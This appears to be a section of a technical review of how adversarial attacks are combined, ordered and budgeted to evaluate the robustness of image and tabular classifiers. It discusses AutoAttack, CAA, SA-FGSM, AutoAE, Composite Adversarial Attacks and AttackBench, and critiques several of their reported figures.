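A cascade saves less time on a robust classifier, because more inputs reach the slow attacks. On the CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, running all four of AutoAttack's attacks on every correctly classified image takes about 3,570 gradient steps per image, if three queries count as one step. APGD with cross-entropy leaves 69% of these images unbroken, and targeted APGD leaves 66%. A cascade in AutoAttack's order would therefore take about 2,420 steps per image, about a third less. With Square Attack first, it would take up to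 2,960.

### Predicted and measured running times

Simonetto and colleagues report how long each attack took on the whole set of rows, so we can test the formula by using these totals instead of the times per input. The predictions below are calculated from their figures, and all times are in seconds.

| Dataset and architecture | Rows broken by CAPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA, predicted | CAA, measured |
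|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, RLN | 99.7% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 88% | 1 | 75 | 10 | 17 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 87% | 5 | 77 | 15 | 25 |
| Lending Club, TabTransformer | 61% | 5 | 124 | 53 | 83 |
| URL, STG | 22% | 2 | 90 | 72 | 73 |
| WiDS, STG | 16% | 3 | 64 | 57 | 59 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 0% | 7 | 157 | 164 | 182 |

As the formula predicts, CAA saves the most time where CAPGD breaks nearly every row, and almost none where CAPGD breaks few. But CAA took longer than predicted on all 20 networks, by 1 to 30 seconds, with a median of about 8. Its largest speed-up was on Lending Club with RLN, where it was 5 times as fast as MOEVA, but the formula predicts more than 40 times.

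A fixed overhead of several seconds per run, such as for the checks between attacks, would explain much of the difference. MOEVA may also use the processors less efficiently when it has only a few rows to attack, but this can't be the reason on CTU-13, where every CAPGD attack failed and MOEVA had to attack the full set in both cases. The surviving rows aren't slower to attack, since MOEVA always runs all its generations. The published times don't separate the parts of a CAA run, so the overhead is only a possible explanation, and an overhead of 8 seconds would not account for the 30 extra seconds on Lending Club with TabTransformer.

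On all five CTU-13 networks, CAA was 8% to 16% slower than MOEVA alone. The formula predicts this, because $s_g$ is zero and running CAPGD therefore saves no time. The tester does learn from the CAPGD run that the gradient attack fails completely, which she could not have known beforehand. If she then tests many versions of the same model, she could run CAPGD only occasionally.

Simonetto and colleagues describe CAA as significantly faster than MOEVA on URL, Lending Club and WiDS, except with the STG architecture. The measured savings vary more than this suggests. On WiDS, CAA cut run time by 8% with STG but only 6% with RLN, and on URL it cut run time by 19% with STG. CAPGD's success rate on the particular network is a better guide to the time saved than the architecture is.

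### Search first, gradient last

Benchaira and Cherif (2026), in *SA-FGSM*, reverse the order and use a chain for images. Their attack starts with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it can leave a local optimum. It ends with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single gradient step of the full size ε. The attack runs as follows:

1. It starts from the original image and sets a temperature $T$.
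2. It adds random noise to the current change and cuts every value back to the range from −ε to +ε. The noise shrinks as the temperature falls.
3. It scores the new image with an energy function. If the energy is higher than before, it accepts the candidate. If the energy is lower by $\Delta$, it accepts the candidate with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
4. It lowers the temperature by a fixed percentage and returns to step 2, keeping a copy of the best image so far.
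5. After the last iteration, it computes the gradient at the best image, moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and cuts the total change back to the limit.

The fastest version, Swift, runs 20 iterations with a starting temperature of 0.5 and lowers it by 10% each time. At first, it has an 82% chance of accepting a candidate that is worse by 0.1. In the last iteration, the temperature is about 0.07 and the chance is 23%.

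SA-FGSM can't save time the way a cascade does, because every image goes through the search, and annealing takes 85% to 94% of the running time. The order is worthwhile only if it breaks more images, and the reported gains are very large. The tests used two adversarially trained networks for each dataset and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Success is the share of all test images that the model mislabels after the attack, including any that it mislabelled before. The Thorough version uses 81 iterations.

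| Dataset and network | APGD | Swift | Thorough | Time per image, APGD | Time per image, Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 40.2% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 714 ms | 53 ms |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 35.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 1,227 ms | 59 ms |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 619 ms | 48 ms |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 65.2% | 95.6% | 94.9% | 638 ms | 79 ms |

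Benchaira and Cherif conclude that gradient attacks get stuck in local optima and that the global search avoids them. One reason to doubt this is that the printed energy is minus the cross-entropy loss, and the algorithm looks for the highest energy. The search would therefore favor images that the classifier labels correctly with more confidence. Either the printed sign is wrong or the search works against the attack.

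Thorough also had a lower success rate than Swift in all four tests, although it ran four times as many iterations and explored more widely. Twenty random steps are very few for a CIFAR image, because a typical random step changes the loss far less than a gradient step.

The last step also overrides most of what the search has done. Suppose ε is 8 and the last step raises a colour value by 8. If the search had already raised the value by 3, the total change would be 11, which the limit cuts to 8. If the search had lowered it by 3, the final change would be +5, and lowering it by 8 would leave no change. The final change is never against the gradient's direction. The search affects only where the attack computes the gradient and which values move by less than ε.

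This probably also explains why SA-FGSM makes shorter changes, another reported advantage. Their average ℓ2 length is 1.35, compared with 1.67 for the gradient attacks other than APGD. Benchaira and Cherif see this as a sign of a more direct path to the decision boundary. But a full change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.74, and if the final step cancels half of the changes, the length falls to 1.23. The reported lengths lie between these two figures.

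The comparison covers only gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, and APGD. It omits Square Attack and a test that replaces annealing with random noise before the same gradient step. Since search added so little on most of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models, a gain of 51 points would be remarkable, and it should be tested independently with the full AutoAttack suite before anyone relies on it.

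To compare speed, Benchaira and Cherif define an efficiency score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{time per image in seconds}} .$$

For Swift on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the formula gives 0.651 / 0.0528, or about 12.3. The printed score is 1.23, and the other printed scores are also about a tenth of the formula's values, so the ranking is unchanged. Swift's running time is less certain, because it is 48 to 79 milliseconds in the detailed results but averages 139 milliseconds in another table.

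In all four tests, FGSM alone has the highest score and the lowest success rate. A weak attack can score well by quickly breaking the easiest images, so the score is a poor way to choose a single attack. But it is the right way to choose the first attack in a two-attack cascade, where it equals $s/c$. FGSM took 5.5 milliseconds per image on the first network and left 64.5% of the images correctly labelled. Running Swift only on those would bring the average time to about 40 milliseconds per image, compared with 53 for Swift alone.

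### When does a shared starting point help?

The best evidence for chains comes from black-box attacks. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) assume that the attacker has her own models for the same task as the target. She runs a gradient attack on her models and sends the resulting input to the target. If it fails to fool the target, she uses it as the starting point for a second attack, which improves the input by repeatedly querying the target. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, calls this "warm starting".

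Warm starting reduced the average number of queries against normally trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models by more than 75% compared with the best query attacks tested. On ImageNet, the gradient-made images alone fooled the target in the intended way only 3.4% of the time, while the combined attack succeeded on nearly all images. An image that fools the target immediately needs no further queries, so the method combines the savings of a cascade with the better starting point of a chain.

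Suya and colleagues attribute the gain to similar decision boundaries. Models for the same task tend to switch classes in similar places, so an image that fools one model is often close to fooling another, which makes it a useful starting point. But at the same image, the gradients of the attacker's model and the target were almost at right angles, and Suya and colleagues found no evidence that the attacker's gradients could guide the search on the target.

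The 75% saving can't be assumed for a white-box suite such as CAA. In the black-box case, the gradient attack has usually succeeded on the attacker's model and fails only because the target is slightly different, whereas in a white-box test it has failed on the target itself. Its final point may be close to the decision boundary, where a short search could find an adversarial example, or it may be in a local optimum that the search would have to leave first. With gradient masking, the gradient may have led the attack away from the nearest adversarial examples, and the original input would then be a better place to start.

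With tabular data, the starting row's validity also matters. MOEVA starts from copies of the original row, which are valid, while CAPGD's failed row may violate several constraints at once. But if that row already fools the classifier and violates only one constraint, it might be an excellent starting point for a search that can repair the violation.

A genetic algorithm's first population can mix gradient-made candidates with others, so there is no need to choose one kind. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) describes such a mixture for attacks on neural-network communication systems. A fast gradient method produces a small part of the first population, and the rest comes from other sources that keep the population varied. If the gradient-made candidates are poor, selection can discard them.

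CAA could do something similar by adding CAPGD's failed attempt to the copies of the original row that MOEVA starts from. A fair test would compare this version with the existing cascade on the same rows and with the same number of generations. It should also count the rows that only the existing cascade breaks, because a misleading starting point can make MOEVA fail on rows it would otherwise break, even when the average improves.

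## How is the set of attacks chosen?

The choice of attacks in a cascade can change both its running time and the robust accuracy, while their order changes only the running time, apart from random variation in the accuracy. Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand, looking for ones that work in different ways. Other researchers have used records of which inputs each attack succeeds on, or have written programs that search for a good combination.

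### Dropping attacks that add nothing

When a tester runs several attacks on the same inputs, an attack is redundant if the others together break every input it breaks. Removing it saves its running time without changing the robust accuracy.

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with two older gradient attacks for tabular data, CPGD and LowProFool, when they designed CAA. Across their 20 networks, CPGD broke 132 rows and LowProFool broke 3. The older attacks broke no rows that CAPGD missed, and CAPGD broke 6,597 others.

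An earlier draft, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), listed CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA as the components of CAA. The 2024 version has only CAPGD and MOEVA, and the overlap counts show that leaving out CPGD did not reduce the number of rows broken in those tests. This result depends on the settings, though, and CPGD might break rows that CAPGD misses if it ran for more than 10 iterations.

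Leaving out the graph search BF* is harder to justify, because it broke 5 rows that both CAPGD and MOEVA missed. Simonetto and colleagues excluded it because of its running time, which was up to 418 times that of CAA (10,472 seconds against 25, on WiDS with TabNet). BF* was faster than CAA on three of the 20 networks. It left a lower robust accuracy than CAA only on Lending Club with STG, where it took 3.4 times as long.

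Adding up the published running times for all 20 networks gives a fairer picture:

| Attack | New rows broken | Total time | New rows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD, run first | 6,732 | 73 s | 92 |
| MOEVA, after CAPGD | at least 953 | 1,696 s | at least 0.56 |
| BF*, after both | 5 | 21,386 s | 0.0002 |

BF* would need more than an hour for each new row. A cascade would run it only on the surviving rows, but even if that cut its time to a tenth, each new row would still take about seven minutes. These rates are rough because the row counts combine five runs, while the times are for one run.

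A tester can compare three candidate attacks by eye, but to choose among a dozen, each with an adjustable running time, she needs a rule that weighs new successes against running time.

### Greedy choice

AutoAE is a program that builds an attack ensemble one attack at a time. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, designed it for image classifiers. A candidate is a pair $\langle A, t\rangle$, which means attack $A$ run for $t$ steps. For an ensemble $E$, let $Q(E)$ be the share of correctly classified images that at least one attack in $E$ breaks. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and a cap on the total number of steps, and then works as follows:

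1. For every candidate, it computes the gain per step,
$$\frac{Q(E + \langle A,t\rangle) - Q(E)}{t}.$$
2. It picks the candidate with the highest value. If several are equal, it takes the one with the fewest steps.
3. If that candidate breaks no new images, or would take the total over the cap, AutoAE stops. Otherwise it adds the candidate to the ensemble and returns to step 1.

At the end, if the ensemble contains the same attack at two lengths, AutoAE removes the shorter run. Liu and colleagues regard this as harmless, but with APGD the longer run may occasionally fail on an image that the shorter run attacked successfully, because it places its checkpoints differently and so follows a different path from the start.

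The method takes little compute because the tester needs to run each candidate attack only once on a set of selection images. She stores which images each one broke and can then compute $Q$ for any ensemble from these results.

Here is an invented example with 100 inputs and three attacks. G takes 1 unit of time and breaks 60 inputs. H takes the same time and breaks 58, but G misses only 3 of those. S, a slow search, takes 20 units and breaks 70, including 18 that G misses, 17 of which H also misses.

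| Round | Gain per unit of cost | Choice | Inputs broken so far | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G 60, H 58, S 3.5 | G | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | H 3, S 0.9 | H | 63 | 2 |
| 3 | S 0.85 | S | 80 | 22 |

H alone looks almost as useful as G, but it adds much less once G is in the ensemble. S comes last despite having the highest success rate of the three, because it needs so much computation for each input it breaks.

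The greedy rule also gives a sensible order for a cascade. Running G, H and then S takes $1 + 0.40 \times 1 + 0.37 \times 20 = 8.8$ units of compute per input on average. Running S first, then G and H, takes about 20.5 units and breaks the same 80 inputs.

A cap on total compute can make AutoAE choose a worse set of attacks. With a cap of 20, AutoAE picks G and H, which leaves no room for S. It stops at 63 broken inputs, although S alone would break 70 within the cap. With a cap of 21, G and S together would break 78, but AutoAE would still stop at 63.

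### What the guarantees cover

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds on how far AutoAE can fall short of the best possible ensemble. Both rely on submodularity, which here means diminishing returns. An attack never gains more by joining a larger ensemble than by joining a smaller one contained in it, because it gains an image only if it breaks one that no earlier attack broke, and a larger ensemble leaves fewer images unbroken.

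The first bound concerns the success rate. Let $T$ be the number of steps that AutoAE's ensemble uses, and let $Q^{*}$ be the highest success rate that any ensemble could reach in $T$ steps. Then

$$Q(E) \ \ge\ \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) Q^{*} \approx 0.63\, Q^{*}.$$

The proof follows the gap $\Delta$ between $Q^{*}$ and the success rate so far. Adding the whole of the best ensemble would close this gap in at most $T$ steps. By diminishing returns, at least one of its attacks must therefore gain $\Delta/T$ or more per step if AutoAE adds it now. AutoAE picks the highest gain per step, so it does at least as well. After an attack of $t$ steps, the gap is at most $\Delta(1 - t/T)$. If the ensemble has $m$ attacks with $t_1, \dots, t_m$ steps, the final gap is at most

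$$Q^{*} \prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\right) \ \le\ Q^{*}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m} <\ \frac{Q^{*}}{e}.$$

$T$ is the budget AutoAE actually used, which may be far below the cap. In the example with a cap of 20, AutoAE used only 2, and 63 inputs is the maximum for a budget of 2. The guarantee therefore holds, but it doesn't compare AutoAE's result with the 70 inputs possible with a budget of 20.

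AutoAE's ensemble can fall much further short of the best one that fits under the cap. Suppose one attack takes 1 unit of compute and breaks 5 inputs, while another takes 20 units and breaks 90, including those 5. The first breaks 5 inputs per unit and the second 4.5, so AutoAE picks the first. If the cap is 20 units, the second no longer fits, and AutoAE breaks 5 inputs when it could have broken 90. The tester can guard against this by comparing AutoAE's ensemble with the best single attack that fits under the cap.

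The second bound concerns the number of steps. Let $E(t)$ be the ensemble cut off after $t$ steps. Liu and colleagues define the expected cost as

$$C(E) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left[1 - Q(E(t))\right].$$

Each term is the share of images still unbroken after $t$ steps, so the sum is the average number of steps before an image breaks. If AutoAE has no cap, the sum for its ensemble is at most four times the lowest possible. As stated, this bound is uninformative for a robust classifier. If 40% of the images withstand every attack, each term is at least 0.4 and the sum is infinite for every ensemble. The bound becomes meaningful if one counts only the images that at least one candidate attack can break.

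Finding the best ensemble is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. In practice, however, the pools are small. Liu and colleagues had five ℓ∞ attacks, with eight possible lengths for each. Each attack is either left out or included at one of its eight lengths, which gives $9^5 = 59{,}049$ ensembles. A computer could check all of them from the stored results and find the best one under the cap, so no guarantee would be needed.

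### AutoAE on 45 defences

Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ limits and one for ℓ2 limits, each capped at 1,000 steps. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two adversarially trained networks. They deliberately chose networks that were not state of the art, because they wanted to know whether an ensemble chosen on weak defences would also work on strong ones. The networks ranked 49th and 14th on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

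AutoAE ran for seven rounds in the ℓ∞ case and five in the ℓ2 case. After it removed the shorter duplicates, the ℓ∞ ensemble had four attacks and the ℓ2 ensemble had three. Both included APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that targets several wrong classes in turn.

Liu and colleagues then ran the two ensembles, without further tuning, on 45 leading defences from the leaderboard. The differences below are AutoAttack's robust accuracy minus AutoAE's, in percentage points:

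| Dataset and limit | Defences | AutoAE lower than AutoAttack | Median difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 20 | 0.055 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

AutoAE never did worse than AutoAttack, and on 29 of the defences it gave a lower robust accuracy than any reported on the leaderboard. Most of the gains are tiny. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, the median difference is five or six images out of 10,000. The practical advantage is more that AutoAE needs less computation, since AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on an image that survives all its attacks.

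AutoAE's pool contained only gradient attacks (the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of five attacks, plus one more for ℓ2), so these results don't show whether search is worth including. They do show that a better mix of gradient attacks can find images that AutoAttack misses, even though AutoAttack includes Square Attack. It is unknown whether adding Square Attack to AutoAE's ensembles would have found still more, although it adds almost nothing on most adversarially trained models.

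Liu and colleagues also let AutoAE choose attacks for the top CIFAR-10 defence alone, by Rebuffi and colleagues, and report that robust accuracy fell from 66.53% to 46.3%, which is hard to believe. The new ensemble combines four standard attacks from the same pool, MultiTargeted, APGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the CW loss, and FAB, for a total of 664 steps. If this slightly different mixture really lowers accuracy by 20 points, AutoAttack and the general version of AutoAE both missed about 2,000 breakable images. The figure needs independent confirmation, which would be easy if someone published the adversarial examples.

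### Searching over chains

In Composite Adversarial Attacks, Mao and colleagues let a genetic algorithm choose which attacks go into a chain, along with their order and settings. For each position in the chain, the algorithm chooses an attack, one of eight perturbation limits and one of eight lengths. The ℓ∞ pool has six attacks and an "identity" attack that leaves the image unchanged, so that the algorithm can also build shorter chains. For chains of three, this gives

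$$(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3 \approx 90 \text{ million}$$

possibilities. The objective to minimise combines success and cost:

$$-\,(\text{number of images broken}) + \alpha \,(\text{total number of steps}).$$

For ℓ∞ attacks, α is 0.001. If the first term is a count of broken images, as printed, breaking one more image justifies 1,000 extra steps, so the number of steps hardly matters. If the program instead used the share of images broken, ten extra steps would be worthwhile only if they broke another 1% of the images, so the same α would favour very short chains.

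Between attacks, the program keeps the total change within the limit by clipping each value for ℓ∞ or scaling down the whole change for ℓ2. For example, it would multiply a change of length 0.7 by 5/7 to meet an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. This could turn a success back into a failure, but Mao and colleagues keep every intermediate output and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds, so their chain is also an attack ensemble.

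The genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, belongs to the same family as the one in MOEVA, but here each member of the population is a chain of attacks. It starts with 20 random chains and produces 10 new ones in each of 40 generations, so it tests about 420 of the 90 million. Mao and colleagues ran it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compared it with other search methods. The table gives robust accuracy on one adversarially trained network:

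| Method of choice | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random chains | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU days |
| Best single attack | 50.12% | not reported |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU days |
| Parallel ensemble from the same pool | 49.58% | not reported |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU days |

Two of the automatic methods found chains that were weaker than the best single attack in the pool, so a large search space is useful only if the method can find the strong attacks in it.

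The best chain consisted of 50 steps of MultiTargeted, another 25 of MultiTargeted, and 125 with the CW loss. On seven CIFAR-10 defences, it left robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. On two ImageNet defences the gains were about 2 points, though Mao and colleagues used only 1,000 test images. The chain also beat the parallel ensemble on all seven CIFAR-10 defences, by 0.2 to 0.9 points with the same amount of computation. This is some evidence that later attacks benefit from the starting points they get from earlier ones.

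The pools also contained attacks that work without the model's gradient, but the algorithm rarely chose them. The best ℓ2 chain did not use Square Attack, though it was in the pool. The ℓ∞ pool included SPSA, which estimates a gradient from pairs of queries. Among the ℓ∞ tasks, the algorithm chose SPSA only when Mao and colleagues ran it on an MNIST network. This fits Croce and Hein's results, in which Square Attack was mostly the strongest single attack on MNIST and rarely on colour photographs. The MNIST chain left 88.24% robust accuracy, only slightly lower than the 88.32% left by the gradient-only chain from CIFAR-10.

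The most striking result comes from a different threat model, in which Mao and colleagues attacked two defences that had withstood simple image changes such as fog, blur, noise and rotation almost perfectly. When the algorithm chained several of these changes, robust accuracy fell to around zero. There was no overall distance limit, so a chain of three could change an image more than any single attack. Some of the drop may therefore come from the larger total change rather than from how the attacks were combined.

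Liu and colleagues object that users of Composite Adversarial Attacks must set α and the chain length, and that good values are hard to know in advance. AutoAE avoids both choices by dividing the gain by the computation used, and it needed about half the GPU time. On the 13 defences with results for both methods, AutoAE's robust accuracy was lower for nine, equal for three and higher for one, even though Mao and colleagues had searched for a separate chain for each defence.

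### Fitting the attacks to one defence

Some defences call for more than a new mixture of standard attacks, because somebody has to adapt the attack to the defence, for example by finding a substitute for a rounding step. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of this work. Their program searches for attacks on one particular defence, and its choices cover three things:

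- the attack and its settings, from eight candidates that include PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack
- the loss, including whether it targets one class and whether it uses logits or probabilities
- changes to the network, either by removing a layer or by giving it a smooth substitute in the backward pass

The program first looks for the changes to the network that help most, using APGD with cross-entropy as a test attack. The altered network serves only to produce candidates, and a success counts only if it fools the original. The program then builds a sequence of three attacks:

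1. It draws 100 images from those that no earlier attack in the sequence has broken.
2. It tries 64 attack configurations on them. A statistical model proposes each one on the basis of earlier results.
3. It keeps the best 16 and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best 4 and tests them on 400.
4. It adds the winner to the sequence, runs it on all remaining images, and returns to step 1.

Step 3 is called successive halving, although here each cut keeps only a quarter of the configurations. It saves a great deal of computation. One round takes

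$$64 \times 100 + 16 \times 200 + 4 \times 400 = 11{,}200$$

attacks on single images. Testing all 64 configurations on 10,000 images would take 640,000. The risk is that a good configuration drops out early by bad luck, since a success rate measured on 100 images can have a standard error of 5 points. In practice the final results were stable, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs.

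Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 models. To keep the comparison fair, they gave AutoAttack a smooth substitute for any non-differentiable layer. The program lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack on ten models and gave similar figures on the rest. These are six examples:

| Defence | Kind | AutoAttack | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | detector that rejects suspicious inputs | 77.64% | 39.54% |
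| Guo and colleagues | transforms the input first | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, with an added defence | distorts the output probabilities | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Hu and colleagues | detector | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| Carmon and colleagues | adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Gowal and colleagues | adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% |

On adversarially trained models, the program tried 192 configurations per model (64 for each of the three attacks) but found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed, and every attack it chose was a variant of APGD. Its large gains over AutoAttack came on defences with unusual components. On the model by Stutz and colleagues, the program was free to choose between gradient and search attacks and combined one of each, APGD and Square Attack, using losses that AutoAttack doesn't use for them. Yao and colleagues report that the two attacks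 complemented each other. When allowed eight attacks instead of three, the program reduced robust accuracy to 26.87%, below the 31.6% that Stutz and colleagues had reached with attacks they designed for their own defence.

Hu and colleagues' detector rejects inputs that the network labels with suspiciously high confidence. Strong attacks tend to produce such inputs, but the program succeeded with plain PGD and a simple loss. A weak attack that looks redundant on ordinary classifiers may therefore be the right one for a classifier with a detector. Yao and colleagues kept several superseded attacks in their pool partly for this reason.

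Automatic search did not replace experts. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the robust accuracy of the same detector to 0% with a handmade attack that moves gradually between the original and the adversarial image. Yao and colleagues' program can only combine the components it has, and these did not include such a gradual move. The program also does not take an attack's running time into account if it is within a fixed limit per image. On an adversarially trained version of the discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, the program reduced robust accuracy to 63.56% with its usual limit of at most 3 seconds per attack, and to 17.70% with a limit of 30 seconds.

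Yao and colleagues report that, not counting the time spent searching for them, their attacks typically run about twice as fast as AutoAttack on the 14 models where the two are similarly strong. On the model by Gowal and colleagues, the chosen attacks took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but the search took another 761. With the search included, the program was slower than AutoAttack on all 24 models. The search saves time overall if a developer reuses the attacks on many similar versions of a model.

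### Steps, queries or seconds?

Any rule that divides an attack's success by the computation it uses depends on how the tester measures computation. AutoAE counts steps, which is reasonable for a pool of gradient attacks because each step needs one gradient. If three queries count as one gradient step, Square Attack with 5,000 queries takes about 1,670 steps. AutoAE's cap of 1,000 steps would have excluded it at that length, no matter how many images it succeeded on.

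Measuring attacks in seconds can change the selection again. For example, the ratio of MOEVA to CAPGD is lower in measured time than in model computation. In the example with G, H and S, suppose S, which takes 20 steps, runs in 5 seconds. After G, S gains 18/5 = 3.6 per second and H gains 3, so the greedy rule now picks S before H. The whole ensemble takes 7 seconds, so a cap of 20 seconds no longer excludes S.

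The unit also affects published claims about speed. Mao and colleagues describe their chain as six times as fast as AutoAttack because it takes 800 gradient evaluations and they count 4,850 for AutoAttack. On Croce and Hein's settings, with three queries per step, AutoAttack takes about 3,570, and the ratio is about 4.5. The printed formula for Mao and colleagues' own objective has a similar problem because it counts steps. MultiTargeted runs once for each of nine wrong classes, so 50 steps need 450 gradient evaluations. The best chain has 200 steps by the formula but 800 gradient evaluations in the results. If the search used the printed formula, it counted only a ninth of MultiTargeted's gradient evaluations.

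Time measured on the tester's own hardware is the best unit for planning her tests. It is less useful in a published comparison because readers' hardware will differ. If the comparison reports gradient steps and queries separately, readers can convert them to time on their own hardware.

### Overfitting to the selection model

A program that tries hundreds of attacks on one model may choose a set that works only on that model. The model's accuracy under those attacks is still a valid upper bound on its true robust accuracy, even if the tester chose the attacks using the test images.

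A set of attacks chosen on one model may work poorly on others. A greedy program that chose its attacks on the CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues would almost certainly leave out Square Attack, a search attack that added at most one image there. On the discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, the remaining attacks could then miss up to 1,384 images that Square Attack breaks. On tabular data, the program could instead drop a useful gradient attack. If it chose its attacks using only the CTU-13 networks, it would drop CAPGD, which never succeeded there. On the other datasets, CAA would then lose most of its speed and fail on hundreds of rows that it breaks with CAPGD.

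Liu and colleagues also warn that if the selection model is so weak that every attack succeeds on nearly every input, the results won't show which ensembles are better.

Attacks chosen on one model seem to overfit only mildly when used on similar models. AutoAE's ensembles were built using two CIFAR-10 networks and still beat AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Mao and colleagues searched for a chain of attacks on one CIFAR-10 network and tested it on seven CIFAR-10 defences. Searching separately on each defence lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.19 points. Nearly all these targets were adversarially trained, however, and Mao and colleagues concede that similar results aren't guaranteed across different kinds of defence. Yao and colleagues found large gains on detectors and input transformations, which shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss on such defences.

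A tester who wants one set of attacks for many models should therefore choose it using several kinds of model, including at least one on which gradient attacks fail. She should also check the results for each model separately, because an attack that matters a lot for one model may barely affect the total. Simonetto and colleagues' 20 networks came close to such a mix, since CAPGD failed completely on five of them and MOEVA fell well short on others.

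Searching for new attacks on each model avoids the problem but makes rankings less fair. If a developer runs AutoAttack on her own model and a search fitted to the model on a competitor's, the competitor's measured robustness will tend to be lower even if the two models are equally robust. A fair ranking requires the same pool of attacks and the same search effort for every model.

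## How much computing budget should each attack get?

Every attack in a suite has a budget, such as 100 iterations for a gradient attack or 5,000 queries for a search. If the budget is too small, the classifier looks more robust than it is. On one network for the CTU-13 traffic data, Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of MOEVA generations in CAA, and robust accuracy fell from 94% to 24%. Giving CAA's gradient attack more iterations did not change robust accuracy on that network.

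### Three units of cost

A tester can measure an attack's computing budget in gradient evaluations, passes through the model, or time. The choice of unit can change which of two attacks needs the smaller budget.

Suppose attack G takes 100 gradient steps on an input, each with one forward and one backward pass. Attack S is a genetic search with 10 generations of 40 candidates. G's steps must run one after another and take 30 milliseconds each. S classifies all 40 candidates of a generation together, which takes 50 milliseconds.

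| Unit | G | S | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations | 100 | 0 | S |
| Forward and backward passes | 200 | 400 | G |
| Time for one input | 3.0 s | 0.5 s | S |

The time also depends on how many inputs the tester attacks at once. With 1,000 inputs in parallel, both attacks use the processor fully, so the time depends mostly on the total amount of computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, G again uses less than S, at 300 units per input compared with 400.

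Real attacks can also take longer despite making fewer backward passes. In *AttackBench*'s comparison on CIFAR-10 (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a version of APGD made 755 backward passes and took 892 seconds, while another gradient attack, PDPGD, made 995 and took 280 seconds. Cinà and colleagues attribute a similar gap on ImageNet to APGD's original code and to the extra search they had added to it.

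The cost formula for a cascade works with any of these units, provided that every attack uses the same one.

### Equal budgets in AttackBench

Researchers who propose a new attack often compare it with older ones that had fewer restarts or iterations. AttackBench is a test program that gives every attack the same maximum budget:

1. It wraps the model in a program that counts the forward and backward passes on each image.
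2. It runs the attack until it finishes or reaches 2,000 passes, which is enough for about 1,000 gradient steps.
3. It records the smallest change that fooled the model at any point in the run. Many attacks return only their last attempt, which may be worse.
4. For each image, it takes the smallest change that any of the attacks found. Together, these changes represent the best known attack.

AttackBench then plots robust accuracy against ε for each attack. A stronger attack has a lower curve, with less area under it. Let $A_i$ be the area under attack $i$'s curve and $A_*$ the area under the curve of the best known attack. Both areas run from zero to $\varepsilon_0$, the limit at which the best known attack breaks every image. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, the attack's optimality is

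$$\xi_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

For example, if clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, then $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9. If the best known area is 3, an attack with an area of 3.6 has an optimality of $(9 - 3.6)/(9 - 3)$, or 90%. An attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ has an optimality of zero. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average optimality over several models.

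Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each relative to the attacks in the test. None reached an average of 100%. For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored highest, with 97.6%. Because the scores are relative, even 100% would not rule out smaller adversarial changes that all the attacks missed.

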